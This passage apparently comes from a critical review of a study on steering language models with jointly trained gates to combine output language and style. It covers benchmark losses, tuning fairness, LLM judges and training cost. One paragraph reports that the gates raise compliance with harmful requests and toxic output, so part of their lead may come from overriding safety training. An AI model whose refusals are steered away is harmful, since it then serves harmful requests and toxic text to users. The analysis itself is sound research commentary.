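which is 0.71 when the strengths are equal and 0.79 when one is three times the other. The small increase may therefore mean only that the joint gates' strengths are less equal.

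The researchers also compared steered activations with those of a model prompted for the same attributes. They projected both onto the steering directions and measured the average difference. For combined attributes, the difference was 8.9 without steering, 10.6 with constant strengths and 4.4 with joint gates. Constant steering therefore moved the model further from how it normally produces such text. Joint gates moved it closer, which may be why they damage the answers less.

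### Effects on general knowledge

To check whether steering damaged knowledge and reasoning, the researchers gave two Llama models four multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Without steering, the models averaged 70.7% correct. Steering two attributes lowered the average to 63.9% with joint gates and 41.6% with constant strengths. The table also shows the results for independent gates and for three attributes.

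| Steering | Llama 3B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.6 |
| Two attributes, constant strength | 51.2 | 32.0 |
| Two attributes, independent gates | 63.0 | 61.2 |
| Two attributes, joint gates | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| Three attributes, constant strength | 47.2 | 31.2 |
| Three attributes, independent gates | 58.1 | 48.3 |
| Three attributes, joint gates | 55.8 | 66.5 |

Random guessing would score about 31% on these tests, so constant steering left the larger model with almost no measurable knowledge. Either kind of gate prevented most of this damage. Joint training raised the score further in the larger model but slightly lowered it in the smaller one.

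These figures cover only four pairs and four triples, so they are much less certain than the results for control. Even with joint gates, the models drop 5 to 11 points, which is a substantial loss for an assistant that has to answer factual questions.

### How fair was the comparison?

Joint gates outperformed the other steering methods, but by how much is uncertain, because the researchers tuned each competing method themselves. Some of their choices probably favored the joint gates.

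The researchers chose a constant strength for each vector while it acted alone, then added both vectors at those strengths at every layer, so the total push was larger than the one they had tuned for. But they trained the joint gates for each pair. A search over constant strengths for the pair would show how much of the gap between the two methods comes from adapting to each token and how much from tuning the two vectors together.

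An appendix describes the K-Steering classifier as linear, although the original method needs a nonlinear one to do more than add a fixed vector. If the description is accurate, the score of 43.2 is weak evidence of how well K-Steering works as designed. The test of *ORBIT* was fairer because the researchers tuned its boost for each combination. But in its own paper, *ORBIT* was tested on tones and personality traits, and it may be less suited to changing the output language.

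Clearer prompts would probably also have helped. For each pair, the researchers simply added a sentence such as "Respond in German, humorously" to the question. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 20 out of 100 even when they asked it only to respond in English.

Prompting also scored badly on behaviors that models are trained to avoid. On single attributes, it averaged 8.4 for complying with harmful requests and 15.4 for toxic text, while gates scored 90.5 and 61.0. Without these two behaviors, prompting would average 86.8 on single attributes, slightly above the gates' 84.8. Part of the joint gates' lead on pairs may therefore come from overriding safety training, which most developers don't want to do.

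Both prompting and single gates scored above 95 for serious, formal, unbiased and nontoxic answers. Models probably write this way by default, so pairs that include these behaviors mainly test the language vector. Some traits remain difficult, such as informal writing, where single gates averaged only 15.4, compared with 48.1 for constant strengths.

Language models also did much of the judging, and the study reports no human ratings. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored style and relevance, a related model scored safety, and a conventional language detector checked the output language. Two larger Qwen judges agreed with the smaller one on 91% to 93% of answers. This makes random scoring errors less of a concern, but all the judge models come from the same family as the model that wrote many of the training examples. If Qwen models share a particular idea of humor, the gates could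 learn it from those examples, and the judges could then favor the resulting answers.

A further test used questions in seven languages absent from the gates' training, including Hindi and Greek. On combinations of a language and a style, joint gates scored 68, compared with 45 for constant strengths and 79 for prompting. The gates carried over to new languages to some extent, but they no longer outperformed prompting.

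### Training for every combination

Training joint gates for one pair of attributes took an average of 4.6 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, only 10% longer than for a single attribute. Training them for all 126 pairs would take about 9.6 hours per model, or three times as long if the developer tries three learning rates for each pair, as the researchers did.

The number of combinations is the bigger problem. The 36 writing traits that Subbiah and colleagues tested can form 58,905 sets of four. At 4.6 minutes per set, training gates for all of them would take about 4,500 hours. A developer could train gates only when a user asks for a combination, but the user would have to wait. The developer would also still need example answers and separately trained gates for each trait.

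Joint gates therefore suit products with a short, stable list of combinations, such as a support assistant that must answer formally in nine languages. Independent gates need no further training when users invent their own combinations, but they scored lower than a simple prompt in eight of the nine models.
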